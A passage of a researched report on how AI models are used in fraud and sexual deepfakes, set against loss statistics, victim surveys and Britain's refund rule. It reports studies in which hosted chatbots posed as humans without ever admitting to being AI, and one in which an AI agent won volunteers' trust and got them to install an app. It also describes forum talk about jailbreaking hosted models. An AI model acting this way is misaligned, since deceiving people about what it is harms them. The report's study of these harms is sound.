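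The banks also have a financial interest in this explanation. They are the only industry that has to refund victims of APP fraud, and UK Finance complains of a "clear asymmetry of liability". It wants technology and telecommunications companies to help pay for fraud prevention, the regulator Ofcom to impose stricter duties on platforms, and marketplaces to verify their sellers. Some of these measures would prevent fraud, and some would shift its cost from banks to other companies. The banks' interest may explain why the report's foreword gives the online share of cases but omits the much smaller online share of losses, though it is no reason to doubt the totals.

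### Open and hosted models

Neither dataset records whether a fraudster used an open-weight model. The British figures have no category for AI, and the American tag does not distinguish an open model from a hosted one, or even a chatbot from a cloned voice. The data therefore cannot show whether publishing weights raised anyone's losses.

Annual totals are also too coarse to test whether fraud increases after a particular release. The 2025 total, for example, combines eight months before the release of Microsoft's VibeVoice speech model with four months after it. Monthly figures would be a better test for the scams in which a cloned voice is most useful, such as the "distress" scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the FBI, so even a large proportional increase would barely change the national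 total of $20.88 billion.

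## Studies of scam operations and of people's ability to spot imitation

People who have worked in scam operations can reveal which software fraudsters use, which loss statistics don't show. Their accounts, the code of software sold to scammers and posts on cybercrime forums all suggest that fraudsters write their messages mainly with hosted models. Openly published models seem to matter more for faking a face on a live video call. Experiments with listeners and chat partners help show how convincing such imitations are.

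### Text in scam compounds

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster spends weeks courting or befriending a stranger online, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The insiders included 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 more senior people, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

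Low-level workers in the scam syndicates find targets and win their trust, and senior staff then take over to extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the early work. Because winning trust takes weeks of messages, workers screen people early and drop those who have little money or reply too rarely. Herley's theory predicts this behavior when each victim takes effort. If a model could win people's trust by itself, the syndicates would have less reason to drop poorer people.

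From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That fear makes sense for a chatbot on a Chinese company's servers, but not for a downloaded model. The instruction therefore suggests that these compounds were not running open-weight models themselves, although some of the best come from China. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the unanimous answer does not show that every compound works this way.

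Scammers already relied on scripts for much of their persuasive writing before generative AI. One trafficking survivor described copying and pasting dialogue that the compound provided. Translation may be the bigger change, because workers can now write fluently in languages they don't speak, which lets them target people in more countries.

A hosted model can refuse a request, but most of a romance scam gives it no reason to. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations covering the early stages of such a scam, had experts check a sample for realism, and ran three companies' moderation tools on the conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%. All of these flags were false alarms, such as a friendly joke that OpenAI's tool classified as harassment. Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of conversations about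 fake tax demands, a cruder type of fraud. The researchers also instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. No response disclosed that it came from an AI.

If a hosted model will write affectionate messages to a stranger, a fraudster gains little from an open-weight model that never refuses. Hosting should prevent more misuse when the request itself reveals the fraud, as with a threatening letter from a fake tax office. The company hosting the model could also look for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations, which it couldn't do with a downloaded model. However, 30 of the 34 insiders reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location and makes their accounts harder to trace.

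Insiders said that the main obstacle to automating the whole conversation was cost, because trafficked labour is still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. Running a model costs very little compared with ordinary wages, but not compared with what a syndicate pays people it forces to work. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would spare the syndicate the API charges, but it would need hardware and people to maintain it. Open weights could therefore matter more for text in future than they do now, unless hosted models become cheap enough first.

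### Software that switches between models

*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. Di Girolamo works for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates conflict and crime, and carried out the study with the Associated Press. The makers sold the software as tools for Chinese businesses expanding abroad and advertised it mainly on Telegram.

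| Product | What it does | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats in over 100 languages and helps a user play a role, such as an expert in some industry | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini, alongside ordinary translation services |
| SCRM Champion | Manages conversations on 15 platforms and suggests or sends replies | OpenAI's models, and possibly others |
| CloudSeven | Lets managers watch workers' screens and produces reports on their behaviour | At least 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen |

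Several models on CloudSeven's list, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, have open weights. But the software reaches all of them through APIs, so they run on somebody else's servers. The list does not show which models customers used, and Di Girolamo could not tell whether the part of the software that monitors workers' screens used any of these models.

Open weights may still help these scammers by giving them more companies to switch between. Di Girolamo points out that a customer who loses access to one model can easily switch to another. Only a few companies can offer a closed model, but any hosting company can offer an open-weight one. If one host closes a scammer's account, the scammer can get the same model from another, perhaps one that checks its customers less carefully.

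### The view from the forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) are more sceptical about how much AI has changed cybercrime. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, they searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI that began after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They found 97,895 threads by December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the search to July 2026. Most users who had adopted AI preferred mainstream hosted products. AI made the biggest difference in activities that were already highly automated and earned little per attempt, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

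The forums also advertised chatbots made for criminals, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with them. People who claimed to have built one of these chatbots admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT could do as well or better. Their product ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021.

After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for hosted models stopped working within days or a week. Jailbreaks for downloaded models kept working, but forum users found that these models were slower, needed more hardware and were much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on hosted models hinder criminals, even though people can get round them. This supports the view that publishing weights makes misuse easier, but only for people willing to accept a weaker model. Since open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones,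 the difference may soon hardly matter to someone who only wants a plausible email.

Some fraudsters on the forums also complained that they were losing victims because of AI. They believed that lonely people were turning to chatbots for romance, and that exposure to generated content had made others more suspicious. If they are right, fraudsters lose part of what they gain from cheaper attacks, because more of them are competing for people who are becoming harder to fool.

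The forums are open to anyone, and Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little insight into professional fraud. Gressel and colleagues studied professionals, so their finding that AI is part of the daily routine does not contradict the sceptical finding from the forums. In both studies, the most popular text tools were hosted.

### Live faces and cloned voices

Scammers could pose in writing as a rich businesswoman long before generative AI, but video calls were harder because a scam compound needed someone who could pass for her. Software that swaps faces live removes this difficulty. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and at least three-quarters described synthetic faces or voices, for example in short video calls meant to reassure a victim.

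One product of this kind is Haotian AI, which its Chinese-language sellers market to scammers. A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* obtained a copy in 2026 and tested it in a Microsoft Teams call. Another person, using a gaming laptop, appeared with the reporter's face, down to the stubble and the bags under the eyes. The face remained convincing even when the impostor pinched his cheek and covered his nose. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, 404 Media found that Haotian had earned its creators more than $4 million and was probably based on open-source face-swap tools. Customers were really paying for technical support.

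Anyone can download the model inside an open-source face-swap tool. Live face swaps also work better when the software runs on the caller's own machine, because sending each frame to a distant server and back causes delay. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swap tools and found that some hosted services offered a live preview but needed further processing on their servers, which made them poorly suited to a continuous call. Publishing weights therefore seems to help fraudsters more with live face swaps than with text.

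But Haotian's income also shows that many criminals need to pay someone to make free software work for them. Investigators can trace the supplier's payments, customers and sales channels. With $4 million in income, Haotian could perhaps have trained its own face-swap model, though the open tools would have saved it time and money. These tools run on a gaming laptop, so a rule that covered only the largest AI models would not affect them.

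The role of open weights in voice cloning is less clear. People can download capable models such as VibeVoice, but good hosted services are also available. For an experiment on voice recognition, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts on YouTube. If a fraudster could do the same, an open-weight model would add little beyond privacy and freedom from account checks. Open weights would matter more if most hosted services required proof of the speaker's consent. One romance scammer quoted by Hughes and colleagues reported answering victims with voice messages in a cloned voice, but did not name the model.

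### A week of chatting with a machine

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could win people's trust. They asked volunteers to chat by text with two strangers every day for a week. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent built on two hosted models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent sent short messages after human-like delays and made occasional typing errors. The volunteers believed both were people. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

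On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. In questionnaires, the volunteers also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007). They had sent it most of their messages, and one called it a very good listener.

Factors other than the AI's charm may explain part of the difference in installations. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, they gave different reasons, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training, and lacked both the experience of a professional scammer and the fear of punishment that drives many workers in the compounds. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can pass for a friendly stranger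 for a week, but weaker evidence that it would defraud more people than an experienced scammer.

When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked it out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which made oddities the volunteers had explained away look like obvious clues. The result also suggests that warning people in advance could help, though a real victim has no human partner to compare with the AI. A warning about AI would also not protect anyone from a human scammer who uses AI only to translate.

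### Recognising a cloned voice

Recognising someone's voice and noticing that a machine produced it are different tasks. Tang and Groh studied recognition by playing pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners, who judged whether each pair came from the same speaker. When a pair came from two different people, they were of the same sex and similar in age and accent.

| Second recording | Judged to be the same speaker |
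|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| An AI clone of the same person | 59% |
| A different person | 26% |
| An AI clone of a different person | 27% |

Listeners accepted the cloned voice as the real person's 59% of the time. They accepted genuine recordings 69% of the time and recordings of a different person 26% of the time, so the clone's rate was about three-quarters of the way from the different person's to the real person's. The result comes mainly from one commercial system, and other systems may do better or worse.

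An earlier experiment by Barrington and colleagues found clones even more convincing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that listeners in that experiment mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Results from other studies of that second task vary widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that many studies report accuracy between 60% and 80%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half in AI voices and half in human ones, all with the same scripts. Accuracy was only 37.5%, worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the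 eight human clips for AI.

That low figure may be largely due to the small number of voices in the study. The AI clips used two voices from a hosted service, neither a clone of a particular person, and two men read all the human clips. The men followed scripts that marked where to hesitate and say "um", which may have made them sound artificial. The study is stronger evidence that people rely on the wrong clues than that they usually do worse than chance. Many listeners treated pauses and filler words as signs of a human, but software can reproduce these too.

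The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the speaker helps people spot a cloned voice. Tang and Groh cite research in which listeners who knew the speaker were better at recognising that two different-sounding recordings came from the same person. That skill could make a mother more likely to overlook small faults in a clone of her son's voice, or help her notice that something is wrong. In one experiment that the 2026 review describes, people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

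These listeners were calm, and the question they were given told them to pay attention to the voice. A frightened parent who hears that a child is in trouble may be thinking about the child instead. Older people, who lose the most to fraud, are also nearly absent from the largest experiment. Only six of the listeners who gave Tang and Groh their age were 65 or over. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes a recording of a real video call in which a fraudster with a swapped face, apparently an older man with a greying beard, flatters an elderly woman, but one call cannot show how often older people believe such callers.

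### A company's checks and a relative's

Imitation can fool institutions too. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters. The employee was at first suspicious of an email about a secret payment, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

The Arup loss was about five times what Americans reported losing to "distress" calls from fake relatives in all of 2025. Many families never report such a scam, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, the case shows that convincing fakes can harm companies as well as individuals. Public accounts do not name the software used, so it is unclear whether open-weight models were involved.

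The employee did check the request, but the video call that settled the matter also came from the fraudsters. Because people recognise fakes so unreliably, a better check does not depend on recognising a face or voice. The employee could have phoned the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own directory. A father who gets a call from his "daughter" can hang up and ring his daughter's own number at no cost.

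A company can make this check a rule. It can require a second person to approve any large payment, delay the payment for a day, and discipline staff who skip these steps. The second person has not been on the call and has no reason to panic. The father, by contrast, has to think of the check himself while the caller tries to stop him, and if his daughter does not answer, he has to decide alone. His bank could provide something like a second approver by pausing an unusual transfer, but he cannot arrange that during the call.

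A business with three employees may have no second approver either, so its position can be closer to the father's than to Arup's.

### Fake faces at identity checks

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often verify new customers online by comparing an identity document with a live video of the applicant's face. A fraudster with someone else's document can try to pass this check by replacing the camera feed with a face-swapped video. This attacks the institution's own defences, and it has to fool software rather than a person.

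The World Economic Forum's review suggests that most tools available in 2024 and 2025 were poor at this. Only five of the 17 face-swap tools worked in real time, and only three of those could feed their output directly into an identity check. Six reproduced facial expressions well, two handled difficult lighting better than the rest, and none could clone a voice. The reviewers relied on claims in the makers' documentation and websites rather than testing the face-swap tools themselves. Makers tend to exaggerate, so real performance may have been worse. The sample was also small, and more capable tools may circulate privately.

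The review also covered eight tools for replacing a camera's picture. Three were free and the others cost about $10 to $3,000. They sometimes worked against checks run in a web browser, but generally failed against newer ones built into an app. The newer checks look for signs of tampering and require the applicant to make unpredictable movements on request, and most of the tools could not respond in time.

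In January 2026 the World Economic Forum expected fake faces to improve quickly over the following 12 to 15 months, partly because researchers publish the code and weights of new face-swap models. It cites iProov, a company that sells identity checks, which recorded a 783% increase during 2024 in attacks that replace the camera's picture. Readers can infer little about the damage from this increase without knowing how many attacks there were the year before or what share succeeded. Defenders can also improve their checks.

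When a fake gets through, individuals may still be harmed. If a fraudster takes out a loan in a stranger's name, the lender may lose the money, but the stranger has to prove the debt is not theirs. The World Economic Forum also lists money laundering among the uses of accounts opened this way. A supply of accounts in other people's names would ease the shortage of money mules, so a weak identity check at one bank can make fraud against other banks' customers more profitable.

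## Surveys of victims and costs that are not money

Someone who has to disprove a loan that a fraudster took out in their name may lose no money. The same is true of most people depicted in fake intimate imagery. Statistics on financial losses miss these victims, so researchers have to survey people about their experiences. The share who report that someone has faked a sexual image of them ranges from about 1% to 36%.

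### How many people report it

In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, Poland and South Korea. The results are a useful baseline. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) analyses the answers about deepfake videos. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) uses a broader question from the same survey.

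Newer surveys focus on young people. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, published *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* in 2026. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) draws on household surveys in 11 countries. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports an online survey of American teenagers, and *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of young Australians.

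| Survey | People questioned | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 paper | 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2023 | A deepfake sexual video of them that someone made, shared or threatened to share | 2.2% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2025 paper | The same adults | An image of them that someone altered to look nude or sexual | 8.0% |
| UNICEF | About 11,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | A sexually explicit deepfake of them in the past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |
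| Thorn | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17, late 2025 | Deepfake nudes of them, ever | 4% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | A sexualised AI image of them, made without consent | 36.3% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, early 2026 | Online sexual victimisation involving AI before 18, of themselves or a close friend | At least 4% |

The first two rows describe the same people, so the gap must come from the questions. The researchers first asked respondents whether anyone had digitally altered an image of them to make it nude or sexual since they turned 18, and 8.0% said yes. They then asked those people whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Of all respondents, 1.2% reported that someone had made a deepfake video of them. The 2.2% also includes sharing and threats. The 8.0% includes pictures altered by hand in Photoshop, while the 1.2% excludes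 all still pictures, including photographs altered to undress someone. The true share for AI-generated imagery in 2023 probably lay between 1.2% and 8.0%.

Steel's figure is nine times Thorn's, which is harder to explain because both surveyed Americans of the same age. Thorn asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". Steel asked about sexualised AI images more widely, including those made with general content-creation software, and 55.3% of the teenagers said they had made at least one. Thorn recruited minors through their parents, and some may have been reluctant to report anything sexual in a survey their parents knew about, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025) describes an earlier Thorn survey of 1,200 young people, in which only one in eight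 personally knew a victim. If more than a third of teenagers were victims, nearly all teenagers would know one. Steel's figure is therefore probably much too high as a measure of deepfake nudes, though it may also count milder images.

UNICEF reached its best-known figure, 1.2 million children in a year, by projecting each country's survey results onto its population of young internet users. The rate reached one in 25 only in some of the countries, although Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) presents it as the rate for all 11. That rate equals Thorn's 4% but is worse, because UNICEF asked about a single year and Thorn about a whole life. UNICEF's interviews ended in early 2025, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), well before Grok began generating undressed images of people on X.

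The Australian figure needs the most care. *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary by the Australian politician Kate Chaney on her website, repeats a comparison of it to "at least one young person in every Australian Year 12 classroom", but that young person may only have a close friend who was a victim. If everyone had four close friends and cases were spread evenly, a rate of one in 25 for "me or a close friend" would mean that fewer than one in 100 were victims themselves.

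### Why more men than women say yes

Men and boys report more of this abuse than women and girls do. In the 2023 survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made a deepfake sexual video of them, a difference too large to be chance. In Thorn's survey, the figures were 5% of boys and 2% of girls, but that difference amounts to roughly ten teenagers and could be chance. The images that researchers have collected, however, overwhelmingly depict women.

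One likely reason is that people can report only the fakes they know about. An extortionist has to tell his target about the fake, and men were about twice as likely as women to report a threat to share a deepfake. A woman whose picture circulates on 4chan may never find out. A Danish woman told Umbach and colleagues that it was hard not to wonder "if you have become a victim yourself without knowing it". Men who had experienced any kind of image-based abuse were also more likely than women to have found it funny or flattering, so the incidents they reported may include more jokes between friends.

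Careless answers also matter when an experience is this rare. If 0.5% of adults had ticked "yes" to everything, they would make up almost a quarter of the 2.2%.

These surveys do not yet show a trend. The share of American teenagers reporting deepfake nudes of themselves was 6% in Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and 4% a year later, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The 2023 survey of adults covers a period when nudification tools were much less common, and it would have to be repeated with the same wording to show whether more people are now victims.

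The surveys also do not show which kind of model made the images. Victims seldom know, because they see only the picture, but the people who made the images could say. In Thorn's survey, 2% of teenagers admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Researchers could use a larger survey to ask such people which tool they used and whether another tool had refused them first. The answers would show how often people used an open-weight model, or a hosted service with no filter, to make an image that another tool had refused to make.

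### What victims lose

Umbach and colleagues asked victims about the effects of their most significant experience. The results cover all image-based abuse, including genuine pictures taken or shared without consent, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of fakes. At least one harm was reported by 61.4% of victims, most often to their mental health (33.4%). Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, and twice as likely to say the offender had abused them in other ways. In written answers, victims described distrust of new partners, terror that others would find out, and heavier drinking to suppress the memory. Many others said the abuse had not affected them, often because the pictures had never spread.

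Respondents in the 2023 survey rated sharing a genuine image as slightly more deserving of criminal punishment than sharing a deepfake, by 0.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The public thus only partly agrees with the view that a fake hurts less because the victim can deny it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) quotes a maker who believed that women "can just say, 'It's not me, this has been faked'".

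Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that sexualized deepfakes do harm even when no one is fooled. In 2018 someone circulated a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. Few people believed it was real, yet it set off widespread sexual abuse and many rape threats. Labels that mark a picture as AI-generated could help against fraud, but if Mahr is right, they would do little for the person depicted. Many fakes already carry such a label, according to Ding and Suresh.

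Some victims respond by leaving social media. For a journalist or a musician, this can mean losing work, and everyone else loses what the victims would have said there. Fear can have a similar effect on people who have not been depicted, and a count of victims leaves out this harm. On average, 26% of children in the ten countries UNICEF Innocenti surveyed worried about people using AI to make fake sexual images.

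Getting pictures removed also takes work, even where the law requires a platform to act. Somebody has to find and report each copy, which usually means the victim has to keep looking at the images. Ding and Suresh point out that many survivors lack the money, health or time for long removal procedures, and that whoever made the pictures can produce new ones in the meantime. In the 2023 survey, 38.8% of victims had reported the abuse to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine, while 30.9% had told nobody. For every response the survey listed, more of the people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful.

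Many children also keep quiet. In Thorn's earlier survey, 62% of the young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of victims had done so. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) estimates that fewer than 1% of such experiences reached the police, social workers or helplines. Victims were four times as likely as other children to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour and self-harm, though some of that difference may arise because offenders target children who are already struggling. UNICEF's figures cover everything from unwanted sexual content to extortion, with or without AI.

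Fraud victims also suffer in ways that a refund does not repair. Cornwell and Watkins estimate that emotional harm, lost work and health care together cost more than the stolen money, so more than half of the combined cost would have remained even if banks had refunded everything stolen. Victims of romance scams may also find it harder to trust strangers who are kind to them, although this is difficult to measure.

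### Images, reports and children

News stories often present statistics from the public bodies that deal with the consequences of this abuse as if they counted victims. Suppose a boy makes 50 fakes of one girl in his class, and two platforms find them. A hotline could record 50 images or two reports, depending on what it counts, but there is only one victim.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, classified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) gives the increase on the year before as 14%. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports a much larger rise for videos alone, from 13 to 3,440. If all these figures use the same definitions,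 the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, so much of the 260-fold rise in videos looks like a change from stills to video. That change is serious, since nearly two-thirds of the videos fell into the most extreme legal category, but it doesn't mean there were 260 times as many victims.

Some of the children in such images do not exist, but others are survivors of real abuse, because offenders fine-tune models on photographs of that abuse. Open weights probably matter more for these images than for anything else in these statistics. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model for its customers can inspect the training pictures, but nobody can inspect those on an offender's own computer.

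Reports from children themselves come closer to a count of people. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, up from 397 in the whole of 2025. Reports may have risen partly because more children know about the service, and one child can report twice. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC says callers to its helpline are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn".

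American figures are the hardest to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child abuse material, mostly from technology companies. Its reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to over 67,000 in 2024. Global Issues calls these "cases", but a single company that starts scanning its systems more thoroughly can file tens of thousands of reports without any change in the number of children harmed. The yearly totals do not separate such bulk reporting from new abuse. The first check before treating the fourteenfold rise as a rise in victims would be a breakdown of reports by company.

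Even reports that lead nowhere take time to read. Fortune (2026) describes a reporting system that already receives tens of millions of reports a year and now has to handle new AI material as well. UNICEF warns that such material makes it harder for police to identify children who need help. An investigator who spends a week looking for a child who turns out not to exist has less time to find real victims. An AI image can therefore harm an abused child who has no connection to it, as well as costing taxpayers money.

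Schools are often the first to deal with fakes that pupils make of each other, and their response can make matters worse. According to Common Sense Media (2026), a middle school in Louisiana expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making nude fakes of her and her friends. It also cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which 12% of American high-school students had heard of someone sharing a sexual deepfake of a person connected with their school. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites a study of teachers' views titled "We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this".

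### Putting a price on distress

Comparing these harms with stolen money, or with the benefits of a release, requires a common unit. Economists often use willingness to pay, the amount people would give up to avoid a harm or reduce its risk. But that amount depends on how much money people have. A 14-year-old with no income can pay almost nothing to prevent a fake of herself, so this method would value her distress below that of a banker who is much less distressed. Asking how much compensation she would accept avoids that limit, but she may reasonably answer that no sum would be enough.

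Court awards are useful because a judge or jury has heard what happened to a particular person. But a victim can sue only if she can identify who made the pictures, and suing is rarely worthwhile unless that person has money. The cases that end in an award are therefore unusual, and their average is a poor guide to the harm done to a girl whose pictures came from an anonymous account.

A third method converts harm into lost years of healthy life and puts the same price on each year, whether the victim is rich or poor. It requires knowing how badly and for how long victims suffer, but the surveys mostly record whether they suffered at all.

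A deeper objection to any total, even an accurate one, is that it ignores who bears the harm. Suppose that a model's release is worth $10 to each of a million users, and that people misuse the model to harm 50 others, with some method valuing the harm to each victim at $100,000. The benefits come to $10 million and the harm to $5 million, so the release appears worthwhile. By this accounting, the users could compensate the victims in full and still be better off, but they don't, and each of the 50 bears a severe harm so that a million strangers can have a small convenience.

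Some people will accept that exchange, as societies do when they allow cars. Others will hold that small gains to many people cannot justify serious harm to a few who never agreed to the risk, especially when those few are children. Using a single dollar total implicitly adopts the first view. Listing the number of people seriously harmed beside the dollar total would leave the question open, and whoever approves a release would have to say how many victims they are prepared to accept.

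## What happens when rules move the cost

A rule that makes someone else pay for fraud or abuse can also reduce the loss, because whoever pays has a reason to prevent it. When such a rule changes on a known date, or differs between two countries, researchers can compare losses with and without the rule, though other conditions usually differ too.

### Cash machines in Britain and America

*The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, describes an early example involving cash machines. When a customer denied making a withdrawal, an American bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with saying that their systems were secure, so anyone who complained must be mistaken or lying.

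A British customer could hardly prove the bank wrong, since the evidence was in the bank's computers. After John Munden, a police constable, complained about withdrawals he did not recognise, a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after his bank refused to let a defence expert examine its systems.

Anderson and Moore reported that British banks suffered more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security, even though this arrangement seemed to favour the British banks. The likely reason was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless. In 1993 Anderson had traced disputed withdrawals to mundane causes, such as dishonest employees and receipts that showed the full account number, which a thief could combine with a PIN seen over the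 customer's shoulder. Only the bank could change what its receipts showed, and it had little reason to do so while customers bore the losses.

The comparison is suggestive but imprecise. The two countries' banks differed in other ways, and a bank that disbelieves customers who report fraud will not keep good records of it.

### Britain's refund rule

For authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, Britain has since adopted a rule closer to the American approach to cash machines. Until October 2024, refunds depended mainly on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator behind the new rule, reports that members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17%.

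Under the compulsory rule that replaced the code, the victim's bank normally has five business days to reimburse the victim, and the bank that received the money covers half. Receiving banks had rarely paid anything before, even though they held the account the fraudster used.

A bank may apply the £85,000 limit, deduct up to £100 per claim, and refuse to refund customers who did not take enough care. If a customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss, the bank cannot make the deduction or refuse a refund for lack of care. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a victim's own accounts, and scams reported after more than 13 months. These exclusions leave many more victims without a refund, while the £85,000 limit has little effect overall because over 95% of the money in eligible claims falls below it.

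Frontier Economics estimates that annual losses to APP fraud over Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant bank transfers, were about 21%, or £73 million, lower after the rule began than in 2023. Banks refunded 65% of the losses, up from 54%. Their refund bill stayed about the same because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total. It would have risen if the rule had only transferred losses to them. Banks also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on prevention, claims handling and compliance.

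The rule covered every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and compared banks with each other instead. If liability made banks more careful, fraud should have fallen most at the banks with the most to lose, which is what happened. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code said that, after a review led by its chief executive, it began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

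Some of this pattern might have appeared anyway. A firm with unusually high fraud in one year will often have less in the next, and firms with poor controls have the easiest improvements to make. APP losses had also fallen between 2021 and 2023, while refunds were still voluntary. But AI and the growth of online payments may have been pushing fraud up. If so, the rule prevented more than £73 million. Frontier Economics considers this likely but could not measure it.

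There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless, which is a common objection to them. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so the rest can't have become less careful because of it. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weaker evidence because they found the test hard to apply. Customers could still become less careful as more of them learn about the refunds.

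### Why one count fell and another rose

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded a 19% rise in APP losses in 2025, which seems to contradict the 21% fall. The starting year does not explain the difference, because UK Finance's 2025 total was also 25% higher than its 2023 total.

The sources differ mainly in how they date a loss. Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, so UK Finance's 2025 total includes some payments from before the rule began. To treat all months alike, Frontier Economics also limits its count to scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objects that this misses many investment and romance scams, which victims are often slow to report.

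UK Finance's total also covers more kinds of payment, including payments by businesses and payments sent abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

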